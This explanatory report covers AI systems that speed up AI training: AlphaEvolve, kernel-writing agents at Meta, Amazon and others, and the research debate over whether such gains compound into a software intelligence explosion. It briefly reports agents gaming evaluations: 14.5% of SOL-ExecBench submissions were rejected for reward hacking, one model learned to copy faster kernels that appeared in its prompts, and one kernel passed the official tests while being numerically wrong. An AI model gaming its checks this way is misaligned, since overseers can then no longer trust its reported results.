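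This gap most likely exists because the companies' starting programs left more room for improvement. Specialists had already worked on Gemini's training code for years, and AlphaEvolve changed only one rule in it. Google DeepMind did not say what AlphaEvolve changed for either company or how good the original code was. Klarna's speedup could mean more training steps per second or fewer steps to reach the same quality. Neither company's gain was self-applied, because the models being trained did not propose the edits and Google did not use those edits to train Gemini.

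Google Cloud customers first got access to AlphaEvolve through a private preview, which Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced in December 2025. Google opened the system to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

The 1% figure from May 2025 appears to be the latest that Google has published for AlphaEvolve's effect on Gemini's training. Google Cloud repeated it in the December announcement, and the May 2026 follow-up gives no new figure. Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026), told investors that it had cut the cost of serving Gemini by 78% in 2025, but that figure covers inference, not training, and Alphabet did not attribute the reduction to AlphaEvolve.

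Google's AI-written kernels have improved since then. Wang and colleagues reported that, on eight production kernels that also had human-written versions, MaxKernel's versions ran 2.32 times as fast as the reference code on average, compared with 2.02 for the human-written ones. The ratio of these averages gives MaxKernel an advantage of about 15% over the human experts. AlphaEvolve had beaten the experts' tiling rule by 23%, but MaxKernel wrote the whole kernels, without access to human-tuned kernel code. All of these figures measure speedups in individual kernels rather than savings in a whole training run.

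## 2025: The dispute over whether such gains compound

Once AlphaEvolve's tiling rule was in production, Gemini had helped to train its own successors, and Google could use those successors to look for the next improvement. In 2025 some researchers thought a loop like this could end in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Others expected progress to run into harder problems or a shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cited AlphaEvolve's 1% gain as an example of AI speeding up AI research, then used company data to try to settle part of the dispute.

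### The arithmetic of a loop

Ten independent savings of 1% each shorten a training run to 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, of its original length, a total saving of 9.6%. Logarithmic gains, defined as −ln(1 − saving), are easier to work with because they add. A 1% saving is a logarithmic gain of 0.01005, and ten of them total 0.1005.

Now suppose the savings come from a closed loop, in which each logarithmic gain is q times the one before. If the first gain is x and q is below 1, the total approaches

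x + qx + q²x + … = x/(1 − q)

With a first saving of 1% and q = 0.5, the total gain is twice the first, a saving of 2.0%. With q = 0.9, it is ten times the first, which is again a saving of 9.6%, although reaching it would take infinitely many rounds. If q is 1 or more, the total gain grows without limit.

| q | Saving after 4 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
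| 0.5 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 3.4% | 6.3% | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 (same as independent savings of 1%) | 3.9% | 9.6% | 26% | none below 100% |
| 1.1 | 4.6% | 14.8% | 81% | none below 100% |

After four rounds, a loop whose gains are shrinking and one whose gains are growing differ by about one percentage point. Four rounds could take a year or more if each one needs a newly trained model. A company could hardly tell from its savings alone which loop it had, because the size of each saving also depends on luck and on which piece of code the engineers chose.

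### What 1% more compute buys

The simplest way to feed a saving back into the loop is to train the next model for longer. Scaling laws predict how much this helps. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for pretraining loss, the loss on unseen text:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.9366. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so 1% more computation allows weights and tokens to increase by about 0.5% each. This lowers the loss to 1.9363, a drop of 0.02%.

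A measure of ability gives a similar result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The paper estimates that the score rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so 1% more compute adds about 0.065 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, and it would take about 15 savings of 1% in training compute to match that gain through scale alone.

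Other channels can be stronger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and most of the rest into experiments. Code that speeds up every run therefore lets researchers test more ideas on the same chips. Automated kernel tuning also frees engineers for other work.

Once AI systems do much of the research, faster inference matters too, because the same chips can run more of these systems. AlphaEvolve's attention kernel did not shorten any training run, but it would help in this way. The largest effects could come from methods that make the next model better at research, since that model would have better ideas for every later change.

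### A growth model for AI research

To work out whether all these channels together lead to acceleration, economists use a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and R the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If they duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1, and doubling the effort less than doubles the speed of progress. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

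If AI systems do all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), and progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, r is 0.5, and each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as long as the one before.

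Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, used this model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assumed that AI has fully automated AI research and argued that progress might then accelerate without more hardware. They also considered AI systems that shorten their successors' training time, so that each cycle of improvement takes less time than the last.

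Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculated how fast such gains could compound. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper with others, including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The calculation uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of earlier estimates for three fields of AI. With these values, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

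The formula x/(1 − q) applies here to time instead of savings. With x = 4.5 months and q = 0.76, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. That is impossible, so the model must fail before then.

The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. Most versions of the model don't allow λ to exceed 1. Historical data constrain the ratio of λ to β better than either value alone, and whether progress accelerates at all depends only on that ratio. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, β is 0.72, and the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17.

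### Estimates of the ratio

The averages come from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared its growth with the growth of software efficiency. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, was entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields extended below it, to 0.73 and 0.38.

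Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. A count of language papers, for example, omits the computer vision research that contributed much to residual connections, which language models rely on. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's computing budget and staff after 2022. In natural logarithms, compute spending grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, research inputs grew by about 1.15 a year, so r is about 0.96, just below the threshold.

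This second measure excludes academic research. If academic inputs grew more slowly than OpenAI's, including them would raise r. The estimates also come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips. Chan and colleagues point out that some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on those chips, which would make the estimates of r too high for a future with fixed hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low.

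The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency, but existing estimates of r use training efficiency. Nobody knows whether returns to research are the same for both.

### The compute-bottleneck argument

The estimates above 1 lead to acceleration only if AI researchers can make progress without a matching increase in compute for experiments. Skeptics doubt this. They argue that machine learning is an experimental science, so a million brilliant researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend most of their time waiting for results. Each new idea also takes more experiments as ideas get harder to find.

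Epoch AI made the argument precise with a standard formula from economics. Let K be the compute for experiments and L the amount of thinking by people and AI systems, both set to 1 for today. If each gets equal weight, then

speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. As L grows and K stays at 1, the L term approaches zero and the speed approaches (½)^(1/ρ). Epoch AI took a value of about −0.4 from a study of labor and machinery in American manufacturing. With that value, even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would make progress only about six times faster.

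Davidson answered this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The economic studies typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labor to capital, while an intelligence explosion would increase the amount of thinking by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Davidson considered a limit below ten times today's speed implausible, and put ρ between −0.2 and 0. The limit is 32 times today's speed at −0.2 and 1,024 times at −0.1, so the argument depends on small differences in a poorly measured number.

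Davidson's strongest reply is that doubling the efficiency of training lets the same chips run twice as many experiments at a given level of model ability. Thinking and experiments then both grow with A, and the condition for acceleration is again that λ exceeds β. Unlike hiring more researchers, making kernels faster increases the number of experiments the chips can run.

A skeptic can reply that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs. When training gets more efficient, companies train better models with the same compute, so each useful experiment still needs as much compute as before. The number of experiments near the frontier then stays the same. Davidson answered that this number has fallen over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms did not improve more slowly. This shows that algorithmic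 progress does not depend only on large experiments. But research staff grew quickly in the same period and may have made up for the drop in experiments, so the past decade is weak evidence about what would happen with no new chips.

Davidson cautiously estimated a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by a factor of at least 100,000 within a year.

Whitfill and Wu looked for evidence in the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If a company could easily replace researchers' time with compute, it should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. By this measure, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, meaning that compute per employee rises by 2.58% when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. A value above 1 means that compute can replace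 researchers' time well enough for the loop to continue.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis with near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, so progress would accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. If they did, human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

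The two results are opposites, and the data are too limited to show which is right. The dataset has only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Most lacked figures for research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies a ratio closer to nine to one. If the true ratio stayed constant, assuming the wrong value would matter little, but if it changed over the decade, the estimate for frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

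Ho and Whitfill also considered a case between the two, in which more thinking always helps but a lack of compute reduces the benefit. For this case they multiply r by the share of research spending that doesn't go to compute, which they put at about one third. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, which is too low to sustain the loop.

### Algorithms that need more compute to pay off

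Fixed hardware may also reduce the value of the ideas themselves. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older network design for language. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The benefit of switching to the Transformer therefore grows with the size of the run, so a company that never built larger clusters would have gained less from it.

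Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show why this matters for a software-only loop. Suppose capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the level of the algorithms. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, and then have no effect until the company buys more chips. Past estimates of r would not reveal this limit, because they come from a period when T was growing quickly.

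They also offer the reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies kept building larger clusters and paid them to look for such methods. With fixed hardware, researchers would look for other ideas, and the historical record can't show how many they would find.

Some improvements don't depend on scale in this way. Gundlach and colleagues found that Adam's advantage over plain gradient descent stayed about the same at different sizes. A faster kernel saves time as soon as a run uses it, although how much it saves depends on the shapes of the matrices. This objection is therefore much weaker for kernel tuning than for new network designs.

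### Replies from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop already is, without assuming that AI has automated all research. They multiplied three numbers: the return to research effort, the gain in research effort per point on the capabilities index, and the number of points gained from more efficient training. The product corresponds to q in the loop arithmetic.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. A 1% rise in efficiency adds 0.065 points, so each point must raise research productivity by 15% for the loop to sustain itself (0.065 × 15% is about 1%). Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points gained since February 2025, that increase is about 9% per point. This makes q about 0.6, so an initial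 gain of 1% would eventually grow to about 2.5%.

Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), cites an estimate of 1.6 times instead of four, and calculates that AI progress as a whole would then be only about 1.2 times faster, because research also needs compute. That speedup, spread over the same 16 points, is about 1.1% per point and gives a q of roughly 0.07. With either figure, the loop amplifies gains but does not sustain itself. But both figures are averages over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the return per point has been rising.

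*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that earlier models combined. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work each chip can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while if only capability improves, the same chips must cover more tasks with less computing for each. An intelligence explosion needs a return above 1 for both.

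Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that drew values from these ranges. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, so it is the more likely obstacle. Better data on how fast efficiency improves would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined.

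The 49% figure probably overstates the chance of an explosion, because Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the compute they need for experiments, which is the main issue in the 2025 dispute.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) objects to the prediction of infinite growth in finite time. The standard equations treat improvement as continuous, but a real loop runs in rounds that each take time. If rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many fit into a year. Growth then can't become infinite in finite time, however large each gain is, though it can still be faster than exponential.

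In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling of efficiency takes about two weeks. They note that large training runs can last three months or more. A company could improve a model after its main training, or speed up inference, without waiting for a new run. But gains that reach the AI researchers only through a newly trained model can't arrive every two weeks unless training becomes much shorter.

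No experiment has settled these questions. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations don't necessarily lead to sustained acceleration. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning computing budgets to research teams and counting the improvements they find, which would test the bottleneck argument directly. They also propose testing how well methods developed in small runs work in large ones.

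### The ceiling on kernel gains

Kernel tuning is a special case in this dispute because its limit is known. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can get at most twice as fast. A whole training run has a similar limit. If utilization is 40% and the chips can reach about 80% of their advertised peak in practice, perfect software would halve the training time. Reflection AI's Beam trained at 21% utilization, so reaching 80% would make its training almost four times faster.

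Better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for a given result by far more. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, doubling utilization from 40% to 80% is equivalent to about eight months of algorithmic progress, and utilization cannot double again after that. They also report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

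Suppose a training run takes 200 days, of which 100 are unavoidable on its chips and 100 are waste. If an AI agent removes 10% of the remaining waste in each round, the run takes about 135 days after ten rounds. A better agent that removes 20% each round gets it down to about 111 days. An agent that doubled in skill every round would get closer to 100 days, but never below it. Better models therefore reach the ceiling sooner, but they can't shorten the run any further after that.

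Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. AI quickly improves one part of the process, and then the parts it hasn't improved determine the speed. The saving formula f(1 − 1/s) describes the same effect within a single run.

Engineers can raise the ceiling, for example by training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. Each new generation of chips is faster and needs new kernels, which again have waste to remove. An AI system that tunes those kernels in days instead of months would save its developer time with every generation, even if each saving did nothing to increase the next.

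There must also be a limit to how much algorithms can improve. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes the distance to that limit as one of the main inputs to its model, but nobody knows how far away it is. If a loop does accelerate for long, most of the gains will have to come from better algorithms and training data. Testing these requires training models, which uses the compute that skeptics expect to run short.

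## Late 2025 to 2026: Kernel-writing agents enter production

Companies began using kernel-writing agents on their own production models while researchers argued about whether such gains compound. Meta has published the most detailed account, which includes a much larger percentage speedup in training than AlphaEvolve found for Gemini.

### Meta's KernelEvolve

Meta ranks advertisements with more than 1,500 models, which run on Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and Meta's own MTIA chips. Each type of chip needs its own version of each kernel. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper from Meta, estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write one version, and new chips arrive every 12 to 18 months.

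Many of these kernels prepare data instead of doing neural network arithmetic. Meta's ranking models use over 200 operations for this, such as shortening a list of page IDs. Even a slow kernel for one of these operations is often much better than none, because if an MTIA chip lacks the kernel, Meta may have to run that step on separate servers, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay.

KernelEvolve, Meta's agent, treats kernel writing as a search:

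1. An engineer specifies the operation, the chip and a performance target.
2. A language model writes candidate kernels, mostly in Triton, a language that compiles for all three types of chip. The model can be Claude 4.5, GPT-5, or one of Meta's own, CWM and Llama.
3. The evaluator compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's and times it. The score is the running time of the compiled PyTorch program divided by the kernel's. A kernel that crashes or gives wrong results scores zero.
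4. KernelEvolve adds the kernel to a tree that records which kernel it came from, then chooses one to develop next. It can simply pick the fastest, or also try less explored branches.
5. The search ends when it reaches the target, uses up its budget or stops making progress.

KernelEvolve builds each prompt from the latest test results, whereas many earlier agents had one fixed prompt for fixing errors and another for improving speed. If a kernel spends its time waiting for memory, KernelEvolve adds documentation on the chip's memory to the prompt. It can also include the history of related kernels, or omit it to start fresh when the search is stuck.

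The documentation is essential for MTIA because Meta keeps the design private and public models were not trained on code for it. Meta's engineers put the chip's manuals, instruction set and optimization advice into a knowledge base. When a search succeeds, KernelEvolve adds what worked to the knowledge base so later searches can start from there.

Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), an engineering post about the same system, describes the correctness test as "bitwise", which would mean the outputs match exactly. The paper mentions only a numerical accuracy check. KernelEvolve solved all 250 KernelBench tasks, and according to the post every kernel was faster than the PyTorch original. Clark recalled in *Import AI 439* that the best model in February 2025 had managed 4% of the hardest tasks, although that figure used torch.compile as the baseline. On Meta's own workloads, kernels ran 1.25 to 17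 times faster than the PyTorch versions.

### A 20% saving for an advertising model

Meta reports that KernelEvolve sped up two whole models. On MTIA chips, it raised the training throughput of an ads model (examples processed per second) by more than 25%. On Nvidia GPUs, it raised inference throughput by more than 60% for Andromeda, the system Meta uses to retrieve ads for its recommendations (Meta, 2024).

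A 25% gain in throughput cuts training time by 20%, since 1/1.25 is 80%. Andromeda's 60% gain cuts chip time per request by 37.5% but saves no training time. The kernels that KernelEvolve replaced must have taken at least 20% of the ads model's original training time, since speeding them up can't save more time than they took. If they became twice as fast on average, they took 40%.

A 20% saving is proportionally twenty times as large as the saving for Gemini. One likely reason is that engineers have had less time to tune code for MTIA than for Google's TPUs. Meta does not describe the MTIA kernels that KernelEvolve replaced, but it says the old version for Andromeda already used torch.compile and the chip vendor's libraries. Meta also does not give the ads model's size or training cost, so a 1% saving on Gemini may well be worth more in total.

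The 20% saving went to an ads model, which predicts how people will respond to ads and can't write code. General language models wrote the kernels, so the ads model did not speed up its own training. Llama comes closest to doing so, because it is one of the models that can write kernels for KernelEvolve, and KernelEvolve made an attention operation in Llama 3.1 8B run 4.6 times faster, although this was for inference rather than training.

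Meta has also started a feedback loop whose gains could compound. It trains smaller models on records of past searches, using the measured speed of the kernels as the reward. Meta says better models find good kernels in fewer steps, and their searches then provide better training data. It has not published results for successive versions, so it is unclear whether the improvements are growing or shrinking. Any improvement between versions would also come mostly from better data, not from faster training.

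### How much a faster kernel speeds up a whole program

In *Kernel-Smith*, Du, Ge and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the chip company MetaX trained a model specifically for evolutionary search. They recorded searches by Gemini 3.0 Pro and used only the steps with the best improvements for reinforcement learning. When they included every step, the model learned to copy the faster kernels that appeared in later prompts.

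They then let several models each improve their KernelBench kernels for 40 rounds. Their model averaged the highest speedup over PyTorch's eager mode, 3.70x, compared with 3.33x for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all of this lead came from short sequences of operations. On complete networks, Claude averaged 2.02x and their model averaged 1.02x.

Their results outside the benchmark are more informative because they measured the same kernels both alone and inside a working program. They contributed kernels to SGLang and LMDeploy, two open-source programs for running language models. The last column of the table shows the share of running time each kernel originally took, estimated with the saving formula.

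| Program and kernel | Speedup of the kernel alone | Effect on the whole program | Estimated share of running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang, preparing data for attention | 4.78 | Typically 0.5% less time per request | 0.7% |
| LMDeploy, choosing which experts process a token | 1.36 | 1.9 to 3.0% more throughput | 7 to 11% |

The kernel with the much smaller speedup helped its program more. In one of the 24 configurations the researchers tested, SGLang became slightly slower. Both programs run models rather than train them, but the same arithmetic applies to training.

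### Measuring the distance to the hardware's limit

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Nvidia, compares kernels with the limits of the company's B200 GPU, because a slow baseline can inflate a speedup. Its 235 problems come from 124 recent models, and 46 of the problems are backward passes, which KernelBench lacks.

For each problem, they calculate the chip's minimum running time, t_min, which is the time for the arithmetic or for moving the data, whichever is longer. A kernel that takes time t, on a problem where the baseline takes t_base, gets the score

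score = (t_base − t_min) ÷ ((t − t_min) + (t_base − t_min))

Suppose the baseline takes 10 milliseconds and the minimum is 1 millisecond. A kernel that takes 10 milliseconds scores 0.5, one that takes 2.5 scores 0.86, and one that reaches the minimum scores 1. Lin and colleagues created the baseline by having AI agents improve the original PyTorch programs. They rejected 14.5% of the agents' submissions for reward hacking.

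Across the benchmark, a solution's speedup over PyTorch was almost unrelated to how close it came to the theoretical minimum runtime (correlation 0.10). Some solutions ran ten times faster than PyTorch but still took more than ten times the minimum. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes the tool that calculates these minimums, also applied it to KernelBench. For the complete networks, the minimum runtime is on average 54.6 times shorter than PyTorch's in eager mode. An agent can therefore beat PyTorch on every KernelBench task, as KernelEvolve did, and still miss most of the possible speedup.

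Both benchmarks also give the agent a specific operation to speed up. *Φ-Bench* (2026) points out that such tasks leave out much of an engineer's work, such as finding the bottleneck in a large program and coordinating changes to several parts of it.

### CompoundingKernel and the supply of measurements

By November 11, 2026, an agent system from Amazon ranked first on three of SOL-ExecBench's four leaderboards. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced a correct kernel for all 235 problems. On the 209 problems of those three leaderboards, its kernels were on average 4.40 times as fast as Nvidia's optimized baseline, with a median of 3.78. Its kernels for single operations averaged 4.04 times the baseline's speed. A perfect kernel for these operations would be about 10 times as fast as the baseline, so the system's kernels still take roughly 2.5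 times the minimum possible time.

The kernels were furthest from the limit on plain matrix multiplication and on complete layers. This makes them less useful for training, which spends much of its time on matrix multiplication. Qu and colleagues have not yet tested the kernels inside a whole program. They plan to do so for inference, and expect smaller gains than for the kernels alone.

CompoundingKernel keeps an archive of every correct kernel for each problem. A language-model controller reads the archive, chooses whether to develop an existing kernel or start a new design, and gives each free agent one idea to try. The agent edits, compiles and times its code until it has a correct kernel. More than a thousand agents worked at once, all using Claude Opus 5.5.

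The archive lets the controller return to slow kernels that have a promising design. In one search, the controller had an agent rewrite the attention step of a kernel that was 9.71 times as fast as the baseline, and the speedup fell to 1.52. The next agent fixed part of the problem, and a third combined the new attention code with the best kernel so far, which raised the speedup to 13.97. The search eventually reached 27.36 in Amazon's own tests. A system that kept only the fastest kernels would have discarded the rewrite. About a third of the final kernels depended at some point on a kernel that was at least 10% slower than the best at the time.

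Early in the run, agents were waiting for GPUs that were busy only 13% of the time. Each agent reserved a GPU for its whole test, including compilation and 12 to 15 seconds of startup, neither of which needed the GPU. Adding agents would only have made the queue longer. Qu and colleagues then moved compilation out of the reserved time, cut startup to milliseconds and made some measurements optional. Reserved time per kernel fell by 71%, which should let the same GPUs test 3.4 times as many kernels (1/0.29). Kernels tested per hour actually rose by a factor of 3.6.

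A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Qu and colleagues compared the controller with a fixed formula for choosing which kernel to develop. With equal time, the controller found a faster kernel on 35 of 38 problems and produced 2.4 times as many correct attempts. With an equal number of attempts, it did better on only 15 of the 38, so its choices were no better than the formula's.

Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements limits the search more than the number of agents does. Their evidence supports this for the early part of the run, when the queue was long. They have not tested the conclusion directly by varying the number of agents. The agents could also become the bottleneck again once measurements are fast enough.

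"Reliable" here mostly means that a test gives the correct result quickly. Timing noise can be small compared with the variation between runs of an agent. *KernelShift* (2026), a benchmark that includes kernels for ordinary processors, found that retiming the same code changed the result by only 0.2%, while three runs of the same agent differed by 4.5%. Researchers comparing two agents therefore need several runs of each to detect a small difference.

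Extra instructions helped less than faster tests. Agents that Qu and colleagues required to consult reference documents wrote kernels that were 2% slower than those of agents that could choose whether to consult them. *JustGoal* (2026) compares an agent that has only a goal with one that also has expert knowledge and a set procedure. It argues that researchers should repeat this comparison for every new model, because a better model may no longer need the help. The slowdown from required reading is consistent with Meta's experience, since the agents at Amazon were writing for a chip with public documentation.

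### Whether CompoundingKernel compounds

Qu and colleagues call the search compounding because later attempts build on earlier ones. This is accumulation rather than compounding, because the model never changed during the run and the researchers do not report using the new kernels to run or train Claude.

The gains also shrank over time. Depending on the leaderboard, 73 to 85% of the improvement in the average score came in the first 15% of the run. This is partly because the score rises slowly as a kernel approaches the limit, but one would also expect this pattern from a fixed model running out of easy improvements.

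The faster testing is closer to compounding. Agents found faults in the system that ran the search and fixed them with human approval, after which it tested kernels 3.6 times as fast. But the gain came mainly from removing one bottleneck. Compounding would require the faster search to help agents find the next improvement to the search itself, and those improvements to keep growing.

### OpenAI's use of Codex to train Codex

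OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) that its researchers had used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run of GPT-5.3-Codex. They had also used early versions of the model to improve the training of later ones. OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself".

In the announcement, OpenAI gives no figure for the training time Codex saved. The 25% speedup it reports for users comes from improvements to the software and infrastructure that serve the model. Good debugging could still help more than a faster kernel, as Reflection AI's fixes to its alerts and hardware checks did. Measuring Codex's contribution would require OpenAI to publish how much time its runs lose to failures with and without the agent.

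The table compares these cases with AlphaEvolve.

| System | Work on training | Reported effect on a whole training run | Did the models help train themselves or their successors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve (Google) | Block sizes for a kernel used by Gemini | 1% less time | Yes |
| KernelEvolve (Meta) | Kernels for an ads model on MTIA | 20% less time, calculated from throughput | No |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Monitoring and debugging GPT-5.3-Codex's run | No figure | Yes |
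| Kernel-Smith (Shanghai AI Laboratory and MetaX) | None reported, since the kernels in use are for inference | No figure | No |
| CompoundingKernel (Amazon) | Kernels for a benchmark, including backward passes | No figure | No |

Of these five, only AlphaEvolve has both a figure for a whole run and a model that helped to train its successors.

### What a compiler is for

Agents can now handle many of the chip-specific details that programmers used to leave to compilers. In CompoundingKernel, 94% of the final kernels include code in PTX, the low-level language that Nvidia's compilers normally produce. In November 2026, the developers of TVM, the open-source compiler that AutoTVM was built for, asked whether agents still need a compiler between them and the hardware.

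*Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) quotes their answer, which is yes, but for a different reason. An agent has to try many versions of a kernel, and each attempt costs time and money. A shared compiler can give agents ready-made tools and catch errors early, while leaving the optimization to the agents. TVM's developers have built checks for memory access and for the timing between parts of a kernel. They have also defined the compiler's internal language in Lean, a proof checker. They can imagine a future compiler that verifies programs without compiling anything.

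Apache TVM (2026) explains that hiding the hardware works well for established kernels and chips. For newer ones, the project has developed TIRx, a language that gives the kernel's author direct control of the hardware. Apache TVM intends it for both human experts and agents.

CompoundingKernel shows why verification matters. Its kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines, too long for people to check as fast as agents write them, and a wrong kernel usually returns plausible numbers. One backward-pass kernel was 5.73 times as fast as the baseline and passed the official tests, but its rounding errors became too large on other matrix sizes. Fixing this reduced the speedup to 4.17 times, and the search later reached 15.20 times from the corrected version. Qu and colleagues found no tool for proving kernels correct that covered the B200's newest instructions, and the best candidate would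 have worked for only about 16% of the problems.

OpenAI is making its Triton compiler more predictable for a similar reason. Barber describes how its engineers used Codex to remove an automatic optimization from Triton and rewrite the kernels that relied on it. The optimization merged a multiplication and the addition that follows it into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. For example, when rounding to three digits, 1.23 × 4.56 is 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61, so subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. The merged instruction subtracts before rounding and gives 0.0088. If the compiler decides when to merge, a small edit elsewhere in a kernel can change the results and mislead an agent about what its edit did. The agents now write the merged instruction explicitly in the kernels where they choose to use it.

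The AI company Together reached a different conclusion with its own system for optimizing inference. Its agents found better optimizations with a program's full source code than with a compiler's simplified description, which the engineers had expected to help. The simplified description could not express some of the optimizations. Reading the full source code took about 20% of the agents' time.

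Klaiber (2026), in *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them*, argues that language models will keep using compilers because compilers need far less computation than a model doing the same work. An ordinary program can plan a chip's memory use in milliseconds, while a language model needs billions of operations for every token of its answer. Klaiber expects models to write kernels and parts of compilers, especially for new chips. Writing parts of compilers could speed up models' own training more than writing one kernel at a time, because an improvement to a compiler can speed up every program it compiles.

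## 2026: Agents rewrite whole training programs

An agent that writes kernels has to keep the results of the computation the same, so it can only make the computation faster. In 2026 several groups gave agents the entire program that trains a model. These agents could also change the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the model's design and the order of the data, all of which affect how much the model learns from each step. Scoring such a change requires training a model, so most of these experiments used models small enough to train in minutes.

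### Anthropic's repeated test

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a task the company sets for every model it releases. The model receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to cut the program's running time as far as it can, without failing any of the tests that check the results. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

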